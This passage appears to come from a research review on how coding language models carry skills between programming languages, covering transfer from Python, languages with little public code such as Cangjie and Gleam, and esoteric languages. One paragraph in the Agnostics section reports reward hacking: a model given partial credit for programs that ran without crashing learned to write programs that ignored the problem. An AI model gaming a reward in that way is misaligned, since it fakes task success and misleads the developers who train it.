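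Wu and colleagues also tested the languages that were in the fine-tuning data. After reinforcement learning in Python, the parallel model did better in the other seven, on average, than models given both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the target language. The researchers suggest that models learn more effectively in languages they know well, but they left that idea for later work. The parallel data did not clearly hurt performance in Python. After 500 steps of reinforcement learning in Python, the parallel model solved 12.36% of problems and the non-parallel one 12.47%, a difference well within the margin of error.

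For writing programs, a developer could train directly in the target language, because the same Codeforces problems and tests work in any language. Wu and colleagues therefore added a task in which the model judges whether a proposed solution to a problem is correct. Training for this task requires solutions written in a particular language, and there may be too few in the target language. They rewarded correct judgements on 6,400 C++ or Python examples, then tested the model in other languages on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so guessing would score 50%. Parallel fine-tuning again gave the best transfer overall, but accuracy reached only the low to mid 60s.

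Parallel programs in eight languages helped Llama with three others, Go, PHP and Ruby, that had no parallel examples. The remedy is therefore relevant to a model that has learned to program in an unusual language. But Llama's pretraining data included all three, so the experiment doesn't show that parallel programs can replace prior knowledge of a language.

### What the model holds in common between languages

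A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers. The model treats two programs as similar if their lists are similar. Wu and colleagues compared these representations for 312 programs that were new to the models, each translated into Go, PHP and Ruby. They checked how often a program was closer to its own translation than to any other program in that language. Fine-tuning on eight languages improved the matching, and using parallel programs, which are the same program written in several languages, improved it further, mainly in the middle layers.

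Wu and colleagues checked their results with a second measure, which subtracts the similarity between unrelated programs, and it gave the same ordering. This ruled out the possibility that a model appeared to match programs better only because it represented all code in a smaller region. The results fit their explanation for the better transfer, but they are correlational, because the researchers did not alter the representations directly to see whether transfer changed.

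Yin and colleagues came closer to a causal test by switching off individual neurons, the units that make up each layer. They scored how much each neuron mattered to a language by multiplying its activity by the effect that a small change in that activity would have on the model's prediction error, then averaging over many code samples. They counted a neuron as specific to a language if it ranked among the highest-scoring neurons and its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other. A separate set of shared neurons was highly active in every language. The table gives the percentage of problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved within three attempts after the researchers set different groups of neurons to zero.

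| Neurons switched off | Number | Python | JavaScript | Java | C++ | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 46.3 | 40.9 | 49.4 | 47.6 | 34.8 |
| Python | 4,656 | 7.9 | 9.2 | 36.6 | 29.3 | 26.8 |
| C++ | 2,290 | 48.2 | 31.1 | 31.7 | 6.7 | 25.0 |
| Go | 315 | 44.5 | 43.9 | 49.4 | 38.4 | 4.3 |
| Shared | 12,087 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 12,087 | 21.3 | 12.4 | 16.5 | 14.6 | 8.0 |

Switching off 315 neurons nearly eliminated the model's ability to write Go but barely affected its Python. This suggests that some of what a model needs for a language is separate from its general programming ability and may involve few neurons. When the neurons shared across languages were switched off, less than 1% of the total, the model solved nothing in any language. That result is harder to interpret because switching off the same number of random neurons also did severe damage. The shared neurons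 may also be needed for writing any text, in which case they aren't evidence of programming knowledge shared across languages.

The links between languages also vary by model. In Llama, removing the Python neurons hurt JavaScript performance almost as much as Python performance. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger model that specialises in code, the same procedure cut the Python score from 76.8% to 43.9% but the JavaScript score only from 98.2% to 97.0%.

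Yin and colleagues also looked for layers that represent what a program does more than how it looks. In layers 8 to 15 of Llama's 32, the same algorithm had similar representations in different languages, and renaming the variables changed them little. Grammatical details, such as whether a word belonged to a loop or a function definition, were hardest to recover at around layer 9 and became easier to recover in the later layers, where the model prepares its output. Wu and colleagues similarly found that equivalent programs had the most similar representations in the middle layers.

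Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step early to translate its intermediate states into words. When CodeLlama, an older coding model, converted a Java loop to Rust, its intermediate states corresponded to words such as "range", "until" and "interval", which come from English and other programming languages and are not keywords in Java or Rust. The model seems to have represented the general idea of a range of numbers before producing Rust's notation for it, two full stops.

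In the same study, a snippet and its translation were more similar to each other than to any of the alternatives about 90% of the time near the end of the network. This figure probably overstates how well the models recognise equivalent programs in general. The snippets came from a teaching website where the solutions to a problem have the same structure, variable names and often comments in every language, so a model could match many of them by their names. The alignment also kept rising until just before the last layer, whereas the other two studies found that it peaked in the middle.

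Language-specific neurons were also harder to find in this study, especially for Java and C#, which closely resemble other languages. The disagreement is partly about method. Kargaran and colleagues selected neurons by how often they were active in each language. When Yin and colleagues tried this on Llama, switching off the supposed Java neurons slightly improved its Java, so how often a neuron is active in a language is evidently a poor guide to whether it matters for that language.

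### Concept attractors

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) suggest a mathematical explanation for how different inputs end up with similar representations. They compare a model's layers to a contractive mapping, a rule that brings any two points closer together each time it is applied. For example, repeatedly halving a number and adding 1 gives 6, 4, 3 and 2.5 if you start from 10, and 1, 1.5 and 1.75 if you start from 0. Both sequences approach 2, the rule's attractor. Chytas and Singh propose that prompts about the same concept similarly move towards a common region. They fitted simple mappings of this kind to the model's internal states, but it is still a hypothesis that the layers work this way.

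In Llama 3.1 8B, the clusters for programming languages appeared at layer 19, and the Python cluster split further by programming style. Chytas and Singh estimated each attractor by averaging the model's internal states over many examples. They could steer the model from one programming language to another without retraining it by intervening on these averages.

The attractors are evidence that the model separates languages as well as connecting them, because each language has its own cluster. This is consistent with the other findings if Llama's middle layers determine what a program should do and its later layers determine the language. That sequence fits Kargaran and colleagues' finding that language-specific neurons are concentrated in layers 18 to 22, and Yin and colleagues' finding that grammatical detail returns in later layers.

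However, all these signs of shared structure appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which reinforcement learning failed to transfer. A common representation of algorithms is therefore not enough for transfer. Reinforcement learning adjusts weights throughout the network, and nothing confines the changes to the parts that languages share. If the easiest way to earn more reward in Python is to adjust the layers that produce Python, the model will not get better at Go. Wu and colleagues did not trace which weights changed, so they could not test this explanation.

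### Training in many languages at once

In *CODEPIVOT*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B only to translate Python programs into nine other languages, then tested it on translating from each of those nine into the others and into Python. For example, the model was trained to translate Python to Haskell and Python to Rust, but never Haskell to Rust.

Training had two stages. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 translations by Claude Sonnet 4 that had passed their tests. They then applied GRPO with 800 new programs for each target language. Their reward gave generous credit to programs that passed only some of the tests:

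reward = (1 − λ^(−x)) / (1 − λ^(−1))

Here x is the share of tests passed, and λ is a constant greater than 1 that sets how much credit a partly correct program gets. If λ is 10, a program that passes half the tests gets 76% of the full reward. With partial credit, the model can learn from a group of failed attempts as long as some passed more tests than others. On translation from Python, reinforcement learning raised the average score from 52.0% to 64.7% with this reward, and to 60.6% when only programs that passed every test earned credit.

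The next table gives first-attempt scores on the directions that the model had not practised, averaged over the source languages for each target.

| Translation into | Before training (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 63 | 83 | 92 |
| JavaScript | 18 | 80 | 86 |
| Ruby | 42 | 68 | 79 |
| Rust | 12 | 53 | 61 |
| C# | 1 | 61 | 71 |
| Haskell | 0 | 26 | 35 |
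| All 81 directions | 20 | 64 | 73 |

Most of the gain came from fine-tuning, and the gain overstates how much the model learned about programming. A coding model that gets only 1% of translations into C# right is probably failing because of something in the test itself, such as the JSON format that Li and colleagues used for all inputs and outputs. The model had also learned to imitate the style of Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote the test's source programs.

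The Python result is the most informative, because the model was not trained to write Python at this stage. Reinforcement learning in the other nine languages still raised its average score on translation into Python by 8.4 points, almost the same as the 8.6 points for the languages it was trained to write. Its score on translation from Haskell to Python, for example, rose from 77% to 83%. This is some of the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning in other languages, including less common ones, can improve performance in a mainstream one. However, the pretraining data had already included a great deal of Python, and every reinforcement learning prompt contained a Python program.

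Li and colleagues also compared their 20,000 examples with 160,000 that paired the same programs in every possible direction. The smaller set led to a higher average score, 53.85% against 48.02%. Pairing each language with Python seems to have been enough, without pairing every language with every other. The larger set contained no new programs, so the result doesn't mean that less data is better in general. The figures also need some caution, because the 53.85% and the 64% in the table describe the same fine-tuning on the same test and should match. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference.

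*GXPO*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, applies the idea of parallel programs to reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem in several languages, and training compares its attempts both within a language and across languages. On several openly available models, the method beat ordinary reinforcement learning on a test covering eight languages, with especially strong gains in Go, PHP, Ruby and Perl. Three of these are the languages that gained little in Wu and colleagues' first experiment, but GXPO rewards programs in many languages directly. Its results therefore show the value of training in several languages together, but don't measure how much training in one would have helped the rest.

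### Does the failure persist in newer models?

Llama 3.1 8B is small and old by current standards, and it solved few of the test problems in any language. A stronger model might make fewer syntax errors and so learn mostly about algorithms from its rewards, which should transfer better. Wu and colleagues considered the higher-scoring Qwen models but avoided them because earlier work suggested that Qwen's training data contained common test problems. They also did not test coding agents or models that reason at length before answering, which they left to future work.

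The weakness extends beyond Llama 3.1. The GXPO researchers describe poor generalisation beyond Python as a general problem of current reinforcement learning for code, and their method improved several other models. *On-Policy Optimization with Group Equivalent Preference for Multi-Programming Language Understanding*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, addresses the same problem in Qwen3-8B, a newer model of similar size. Its method rewards correct translations between languages and trains the model to treat equivalent versions of a program as equally good. Like GXPO, it uses several languages from the start, so it doesn't repeat the single-language experiment.

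Developers of larger models have also moved to training in several languages. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on coding tasks in multiple languages, partly to keep the model from overfitting to one. The Qwen team wanted it to learn how languages differ in standard libraries, data types and error handling, which it can't learn from Python problems alone. Developers can also apply reinforcement learning directly in the language of interest. In *From Reasoning to Code*, Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues (2025) did this with small Qwen2.5 coding models for Prolog, a logic programming language with relatively little public code.

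These choices suggest that developers don't rely on single-language training to transfer, but they don't show how well it would transfer in a strong model. Measuring that would require training a modern model with rewards in only one language and testing it in many. *MULTI-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) provides suitable tests by extending LiveCodeBench, a popular Python benchmark that keeps adding new problems, to other languages. Because the problems have known release dates, researchers can choose ones released after a model's training data was collected, which would address the concern that led Wu and colleagues to avoid Qwen.

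## Teaching models languages with little public code

A developer who wants a model to write OCaml or Racket can teach it the language directly instead of relying on transfer from Python. The effort required depends on how much code exists in the language, whether the developer can retrain the model, and how hard the programs are. The models in these experiments had already been trained on large amounts of mainstream code, so most of the evidence concerns transfer from mainstream languages to less common ones.

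### Python functions turned into training data

Some languages have little public code, which limits what a model can gain from training on it for longer. The Stack, a large public collection of code from GitHub, has 64 gigabytes of Python, about 1 gigabyte of OCaml and half a gigabyte of Racket and its parent language Scheme. In *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs*, Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2023) trained a small model for several more passes over this data. The model barely improved at OCaml and Racket and got worse at Lua. They also had a larger model write its own Racket examples, and four of the first five had bugs.

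Their alternative, MultiPL-T, starts from Python:

1. Select good Python functions. Of 22.3 million in The Stack, 432,361 had a written description, used only the standard library and passed several other checks.
2. Have a model write tests for each function, and keep the functions whose tests pass and run at least 90% of the lines. This left 133,168.
3. Have StarCoderBase-15B, a 15-billion-parameter model trained on The Stack, translate each function 50 times, or 100 times for OCaml.
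4. Translate the tests with an ordinary program, which doesn't make a language model's mistakes, and discard every function that fails them.
5. Remove near-duplicates and fine-tune on the rest.

The table gives first-attempt scores on translated versions of HumanEval, the set of Python problems that Chen and colleagues wrote to test Codex.

| Language | Functions for fine-tuning | StarCoderBase-15B before (%) | After (%) | Code Llama 70B before (%) | After (%) |
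|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCaml | 43,401 | 6.9 | 19.9 | 23.2 | 29.3 |
| Racket | 40,510 | 11.8 | 21.0 | 21.9 | 33.1 |
| R | 37,592 | 10.2 | 17.3 | 23.0 | 28.5 |
| Julia | 45,000 | 21.1 | 35.2 | 41.9 | 44.5 |
| Lua | 48,194 | 26.6 | 31.0 | 41.7 | 44.9 |

The scores are slightly inflated, because Cassano and colleagues tested each model after every pass over the data and reported the best result. But the gains appear in every language, and data generated by a 15-billion-parameter model improved a model nearly five times as large. Using tests to filter the training data was essential, since without them, fine-tuning on Racket left StarCoderBase-15B at 11.6%, no better than before.

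A control experiment suggests that the models were mostly learning how to express familiar functions in Racket. The 1-billion-parameter StarCoderBase had already been trained on the original Python functions, and fine-tuning it on them again left its Python score unchanged, at about 15%. Fine-tuning it on Racket translations of functions from the same set raised its Racket score from 4.7% to 11.3%.

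Cassano and colleagues estimate that the whole project, including all the experiments across five languages, took about 550 days of computing on one A100 graphics processor. That is about 5% of the computing used to pretrain StarCoderBase. Generating the data took nearly three-quarters of the 550 days. Once the data existed, fine-tuning the 15-billion-parameter model took eight hours on eight newer processors.

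MultiPL-T teaches only part of a language, since every training example is a single function that uses only the standard library. On 14 new problems involving custom data types, helper functions and outside libraries, the larger StarCoderBase improved in Racket and Lua after fine-tuning, but its OCaml score fell from 51% to 43%. The method also needs a model that can already produce a correct translation once in 50 or 100 attempts. The researchers thought it unlikely to work unchanged for a language the model had never seen.

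### Cangjie with a two-thousand-token reference sheet

Huawei released Cangjie in 2024 as a general-purpose language for apps on its HarmonyOS operating system, so the models of 2025 had seen little of it. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, translated 248 Python problems into Cangjie by hand to make a test called CangjieBench. It includes all 164 HumanEval problems, which each require writing one function. The other 84 each require writing a class, which bundles data with the functions that work on it.

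The researchers didn't train any models. They compared several kinds of help:

- a reference sheet of 2,146 tokens that covers the basics of the language, from variables and loops to classes
- retrieval, which searches the official documentation or a collection of public Cangjie code and pastes the best matches into the prompt
- a coding agent that can read the documentation, run the compiler and revise its program

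| Help | GPT-5 (%) | Kimi-K2 (%) | Qwen3-Coder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 15.3 | 2.8 |
| Retrieved documentation | 26.2 | 23.8 | 14.1 |
| Retrieved code | 33.9 | 23.0 | 16.5 |
| Reference sheet | 50.4 | 40.7 | 33.9 |
| Coding agent | 66.9 | 31.9 | 21.4 |

These are first-attempt scores, and Qwen3-Coder's agent score is the better of two agent programs. With a couple of thousand tokens of material, GPT-5 went from solving almost none of the problems to solving half. Retrieval did worse although it drew on far more material, partly because the search often returned the wrong pages. For a task that involved cutting up text, it returned pages about lists, and the model called a `substring` function, which Cangjie doesn't have.

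The reference sheet supplied most of the Cangjie syntax that the models lacked, but little library knowledge. Without the sheet, about 84% of failures came from using another language's syntax, such as Python's `if x > 0:` where Cangjie requires brackets around the condition. When models had the sheet, foreign syntax caused only 30% of failures. Library mistakes, such as calls to functions that don't exist, caused 35%, and data type errors caused 16%.

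Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the algorithms and lack only the syntax. The results for single functions fit this well: when GPT-5 had the reference sheet, 95% of its programs that compiled also passed the tests. For whole classes the figure was 59%, so GPT-5 lacked more than syntax there. HumanEval is also an old and easy test, and GPT-5 had probably been trained on many of its problems in Python.

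Familiarity with Python could also hurt performance. When the researchers added a correct Python solution to the prompt, GPT-5's score with the reference sheet fell from 50.4% to 37.9%, because it copied Python conventions that the compiler rejected. The same solutions raised the agent's score from 66.9% to 77.0%. The agent could use the compiler's messages to fix these errors and still benefit from the algorithm.

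The agent used about 390,000 tokens per function. Ten separate attempts with the reference sheet used about 46,000, and at least one of the ten was correct for 96% of the functions, compared with 85% for a single run of the agent. With the reference sheet, ten attempts and tests to identify a correct program, GPT-5 could therefore solve nearly all the simple problems in a language with little public code.

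### Learning from documentation and a compiler

An agent's success depends partly on the tools it has. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built ILA-agent to learn a language while solving a problem, without training or a collection of example code. It can browse the documentation's table of contents, search by meaning, look up a data type, run trial snippets and submit a solution to public tests. It gets 15 turns, and its final score is based on separate hidden tests.

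The researchers made their own Cangjie test, Cangjie-bench, which has 155 problems adapted from HumanEval, 165 Java programs to translate and 32 broken Cangjie programs to repair. The table gives the results for writing programs from a description.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 (%) | Qwen3-Max (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 3 | 8 | 45 |
| One round of retrieval | 40 | 46 | 59 |
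| Up to five rounds of retrieval | 47 | 53 | 66 |
| ILA-agent | 63 | 74 | 82 |

Much of the benefit came from running code. When Shen and colleagues removed the tools for running and submitting programs, Qwen3-Max's score fell from 74% to 54%, about what it scored with repeated retrieval. Removing the search tool lowered the score as much, and removing the type lookup lowered it to 57%. The agent needed both the documentation and a way to check its understanding. It could also try again after failing a public test, which gave it an advantage over retrieval that has nothing to do with learning a language.

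Repairing programs was much easier. With no help, the three models fixed between 56% and 66% of the broken programs, although DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max could write almost no Cangjie from a description. Each broken program compiled and contained a single bug, so it was also an example of correct syntax.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's unaided 45% is surprising, because Shen and colleagues chose Cangjie expecting models to have seen little of it. GPT-5 solved only 7% of the HumanEval problems in CangjieBench without help. The two tests differ in detail, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data most likely included a fair amount of Cangjie. If so, the language was no longer truly unfamiliar to some models little more than a year after its release.

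### Training and prompting compared

Shen and colleagues also report that their agent beat models fine-tuned on Cangjie, and conclude that learning from documentation works better than fine-tuning when data is so scarce. The comparison doesn't support such a general claim, because the fine-tuned models had about 7 billion parameters and came from older families, while the agent ran on some of the strongest models of 2025. Even so, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to translate Java into Cangjie got 61% of the programs right, compared with 64% for DeepSeek-V3.2 as an agent and 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with repeated retrieval.

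Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) made a fairer comparison in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* by keeping the model the same. They studied Gleam and MoonBit, two general-purpose languages with almost no public code. In July 2025, GitHub had 2,900 Gleam projects and 400 MoonBit projects, against 21.5 million in Python. The researchers gathered nearly all the recent code they could find, plus the official documentation, totalling 28.3 million tokens for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit. By comparison, the Java-only model of Athiwaratkun and colleagues was trained on 210 billion tokens of Java.

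Further pretraining on raw code can undo instruction tuning, so it works best on a base model, which can't follow instructions reliably. Giagnorio and colleagues got round this with simple arithmetic on the models' weights:

final weights = base model trained on the new language + (instruction-tuned model − original base model)

The difference in brackets is the change made by instruction tuning. Adding it to the newly trained model restores the model's ability to follow instructions without repeating the tuning, and the addition can run on an ordinary CPU. The table shows first-attempt scores for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on 227 hard problems.

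| Method | Gleam (%) | MoonBit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Short manual in the prompt | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| Fine-tuning on functions with descriptions | 3.0 | 10.9 |
| Further pretraining on all code and documentation | 12.5 | 25.9 |
| Further pretraining plus the instruction-tuning difference | 26.1 | 32.6 |

Training clearly beat prompting, even though the researchers tailored the manual to the test problems. Further pretraining probably beat fine-tuning because it could use whole files, whereas fine-tuning needed functions with written descriptions and had only 3.6 million tokens of Gleam and half a million of MoonBit. The results are consistent with the success of the Cangjie reference sheet, which was achieved with a stronger model on easier problems. On HumanEval, the manual raised Qwen 2.5 Coder's score in MoonBit from 11% to 32%. The researchers did not test an agent,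 so the best result without training might be higher.

The same model solved 71% of the hard problems in Python, 33% in Racket and 32% in Haskell. With fewer than 14 million tokens of MoonBit, it wrote that language about as well as Racket and Haskell, which are both decades old. This is partly because MoonBit looks a lot like Rust, which the model knew. Giagnorio and colleagues also could not rule out that the model had seen a little Gleam or MoonBit before.

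Their tests of other models suggest that "low-resource" covers very different situations. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in early 2025, scored as follows on the hard problems:

| Language | GitHub projects | o3-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 88.9 |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 86.4 |
| R | 981,000 | 80.1 |
| Lua | 517,000 | 69.1 |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 84.0 |
| Julia | 81,000 | 73.2 |
| Racket | 22,200 | 52.1 |
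| Gleam | 2,900 | 0.2 |
| MoonBit | 400 | 1.1 |

o3-mini could already write code in languages with tens of thousands of public projects, though its scores did not always rise with the number of projects. It failed almost completely in languages with a few thousand projects or fewer, and most of its failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors. Newer models probably score higher in languages like Racket. Whether they can also write Gleam without help depends on how much Gleam code their training data includes.

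### Rewards from program output alone

Reinforcement learning can teach a model a language without any examples of it, if the model sometimes writes a working program. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) made this practical for almost any language by judging programs only by what they print, as Wu and colleagues also did with their contest tests. To add a language, a developer writes a short file with instructions for installing it and running a program. The researchers prepared OCaml and Fortran in about an hour each.

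Researchers trained Qwen 3 4B, a small model, on 5,369 programming contest problems, separately for each language. Training took about 12 hours on a single server in tuning runs with Lua. On a separate set of 499 contest problems, the share the model solved on its first attempt rose from 0% to 15% in Fortran, from 1% to 7% in OCaml, from 11% to 23% in Lua and from 10% to 22% in Julia. Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, scored 6% in both Fortran and OCaml with its extended reasoning switched off.

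A model can learn to program in Fortran from very little prior ability. Before training, the model solved contest problems in only 158 of roughly 170,000 attempts (0.09%). To help it get started, the researchers had o3, another OpenAI model, read some faulty programs and write advice on common Fortran mistakes, which they added to the prompt. They left the advice out of the final test, so the model must have learned what it needed during training. Fine-tuning the same model on nearly 2,000 Fortran solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4 raised its score only to 3%.

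In OCaml, the share of programs with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. The share with faulty logic rose from 18% to 25%, probably because simpler mistakes had been hiding the logic errors. These percentages are approximate because another model classified the errors. They suggest that the training mostly taught OCaml rather than better problem-solving.

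Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues gave no credit for partly successful programs, unlike Li and colleagues, who rewarded the share of tests passed. In a trial with Lua, Boruch-Gruszecki's team instead gave a fifth of the full reward to programs that ran without crashing but printed a wrong answer. The model learned to earn this partial reward by writing programs that ignored the problem. It scored 13% on held-out contest problems in one run and 16% in another, compared with 25% without partial credit.

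### A price for models that already know Python

In these studies, a model that is already fluent in mainstream languages can learn a new one with fairly little material or training. A two-thousand-token reference sheet is enough for simple functions, while moderate skill on harder problems takes some 14 million tokens of code, or a day or less of reinforcement learning. Each method relies on the model's existing fluency. MultiPL-T translates Python functions that the model can already understand. Agents can interpret a compiler's error messages because they have debugged similar programs in other languages. Reinforcement learning can only start if the model occasionally solves a problem.

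Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also provide rare evidence on transfer from languages with less public code to a mainstream one. They trained five models separately in Lua, Julia and R, then tested all 15 trained models in Python. Training raised scores in the trained language by about 7 percentage points on average, but Python scores by only about half a point. The researchers present these results as evidence that training in one language doesn't harm others. This is broadly true for Python, but Qwen 3 4B's score in R fell from 10% to 3% after training in Lua.

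The tiny gain in Python fits Wu and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning in one language improves performance in others only slightly. But all five models already wrote Python much better than the language they were practising, so the result doesn't show how a model that didn't know Python would do. If training mainly taught them the syntax and built-in functions of Lua or R, little of what they learned could improve their Python.

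Materials for teaching Python to a model trained only on obscure code would be easy to find, since Python's manuals, interpreters and public code are free and far more plentiful than anything available for Cangjie or MoonBit. These experiments don't show whether such a model would have enough general programming skill to use those materials as efficiently. Tests with deliberately strange languages, and with a model that had no code in its pretraining, come closer to answering that.

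## Esoteric languages, with and without an interpreter

In March 2026, models that could solve all 80 problems of a new test in Python solved at most nine in any of five esoteric languages, including Brainfuck. Three months later, mostly the same researchers gave models an interpreter and a place to store files, and the best model solved 319 of 320 problems across four of those languages. All of these models already knew mainstream languages well, so the evidence concerns transfer from mainstream languages to esoteric ones.

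### Eighty problems in five strange languages

Sharma and Chopra divided the problems in EsoLang-Bench into four levels of 20, running from tasks like adding two integers to tasks like counting the pairs in a list that are out of order. A program counts as correct only if its output matches exactly on all six tests. They tested GPT-5.4 (at its "xhigh" reasoning setting), o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5, and prompted each of them in five ways:

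- with the language's documentation and the problem
- with three solved examples as well
- with up to five rounds of revision, in which the model saw its program's output on each test beside the expected output
- with the same rounds plus written comments from a separate critic
- with a pipeline that planned in pseudocode, translated the plan and criticised the result

The table gives the best score in each language across all models and these methods, along with the GitHub projects tagged with that language.

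| Language | How a program works | Projects | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Befunge-98 | Commands sit on a grid, and execution can move in four directions | 86 | 11.2 |
| Brainfuck | Eight commands change a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2 |
| Shakespeare | Characters in a play change each other's values by talking | 11 | 2.5 |
| Unlambda | Functions apply to other functions, with no variables | 25 | 1.2 |
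| Whitespace | Spaces, tabs and line breaks are the only commands | 125 | 0 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, while Qwen and Kimi each missed one problem per language. In the esoteric languages, no model solved anything above the easiest level. The 11.2% in Befunge-98 comes from GPT-5.4, which solved nine of the 20 easy problems when it could revise its programs. Repeated attempts from documentation alone didn't help much. GPT-5.4 solved 8.8% of the problems in Befunge-98 and 3.8% in Brainfuck within eight tries.

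Sharma and Chopra put the average gain from solved examples at 0.8 percentage points. Their results table implies a gain of only 0.25 points, since the models solved 31 of 2,000 problems with examples and 26 without. According to the main text, the examples revealed no solutions to test problems, but an appendix lists them as test problems, including Hello World and adding two integers. If the appendix is right, a model could have scored three out of 80 by copying solutions from its prompt, but scores were lower than that in 20 of the 25 combinations of model and language.

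Examples had helped more in an earlier test with narrower tasks. In *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) asked six models to print two-letter words in Befunge. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 19% of the time with one example in the prompt and 72% with ten, probably because it could adapt a program that printed one word to print another. No model could write a Befunge program for factorials. In Brainfuck, OpenAI's o1 copied a five-character string correctly 95% of the time but sorted five items correctly only 1% of the time.

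### Programs that don't parse and programs that do the wrong thing

GPT-5.4 failed in different ways depending on the language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the interpreter rejected only 15–20% of its attempts before running them, while 35–60% ran and printed the wrong answer. In the latter, GPT-5.4 had typically chosen a suitable algorithm but moved the pointer one cell too far or sent execution in the wrong direction at a branch. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of attempts didn't parse. Its Shakespeare programs, for example, had characters speak before introducing them.

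Sharma and Chopra think this is because models have seen too little of the three rarest languages to learn the syntax. They think models have seen enough Brainfuck and Befunge-98 to write programs that parse, but can't translate an algorithm into so few commands.

The paper's project counts don't fit this explanation. Befunge-98 has fewer projects than Whitespace, yet models wrote Befunge-98 that parsed and never wrote Whitespace that did. How strict each language is may explain this difference better. A Brainfuck interpreter ignores every character other than the eight commands, so a program fails to parse only if its brackets are mismatched. Avoiding that takes hardly any knowledge of syntax. A Shakespeare program, by contrast, can break rules about introductions, stage directions and scene numbers.

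The split also changed between versions of the study. On the original project page, Sharma and Chopra reported that crashes during execution made up 59% of errors in Shakespeare and 93% in Befunge-98. The Shakespeare programs that crashed must have parsed first. In the revised version, most Shakespeare programs don't parse, and wrong answers are the main problem in Befunge-98. These measurements are too unstable to support a theory that depends on which languages fail at which stage.

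The zero score in Whitespace is especially doubtful. Sharma and Chopra checked that the models' tokenisers, which split text into tokens, can represent Whitespace programs exactly. They also told the models to output only invisible characters, but the models still added headings and explanations. However, a Whitespace program normally begins with spaces and ends with three line breaks, so any software that trims blank space from the ends of an answer would break it. Sharma and Chopra also describe Whitespace as a language that ignores visible characters, yet report that the interpreter rejected programs for containing them. An interpreter that ignored visible characters might still not have run many of these answers correctly, because the spaces between English words would have counted as commands.

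### Scarce data or difficult languages

Sharma and Chopra argue that the low scores come more from scarce data than from the languages' awkward design. They point out that AI systems have reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and improved on decades-old algorithms. Models also write good code in Rust, which is less common than Python. They argue that these successes would be hard to explain if difficulty alone could push scores towards zero.

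This argument is weaker than it looks. The olympiad problems were hard, but the systems worked on them in familiar notations designed to be usable. To separate the effects of familiarity and usability, we'd need to know how models perform in a language that is awkward but common, or rare but well designed.

*LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models in FORM, a practical language for symbolic algebra with almost no public code. On two of its three sets of problems, the models wrote no valid programs without documentation, so scarcity alone can bring a score to zero. Documentation can make up for much of that scarcity in a practical language, as the short reference sheet for Cangjie did. The models in EsoLang-Bench had documentation for every problem and still failed, although one of the benchmark's authors had used it, along with an interpreter,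 to write solutions to most of the problems from scratch. This suggests that the design of the languages matters a great deal.

Resemblance to a familiar language also makes a difference. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper by Wang, Amjith and colleagues, tested models in four small languages, including Minipy and Pyth. Both are close relatives of Python. Adding solutions that people had checked by hand to the prompt raised one score in Pyth from 17% to 31%, and another in Minipy from 51% to 65%. Sharma and Chopra attribute such gains to syntax nearly identical to Python's. That doesn't describe Pyth very well, because each of its commands is a single character that comes before its inputs, and adding 3 and 4 looks like this:

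```
+3 4
```

Pyth resembles Python mainly in what its commands do. They work on numbers, strings and lists, and addition is built in, so programmers don't have to construct it from operations on memory cells. A model that knows Python may therefore learn a language more easily if only the spelling of its operations is unfamiliar than if the operations themselves are unfamiliar.

Unfamiliar notation can still make models less accurate. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave 11 models the formal rules of a small version of C and asked what various programs would do. They then changed the symbols in two ways while keeping the language's structure. One variant swapped the meanings of the usual operators, so that `+` subtracted. The other replaced operators and keywords with letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script.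 The best models predicted the final result up to 90% of the time under the ordinary rules. Accuracy fell by as much as 40–60 percentage points when the symbols changed and the programs became more complex.

This is good evidence that unfamiliarity hurts models' performance even when a language's design is no harder. It isn't a perfect control, because the rare letters made programs longer for the models (a typical simple one took 142 tokens instead of 81), and swapping `+` and `-` is misleading. The models also had to predict what programs do, not write them.

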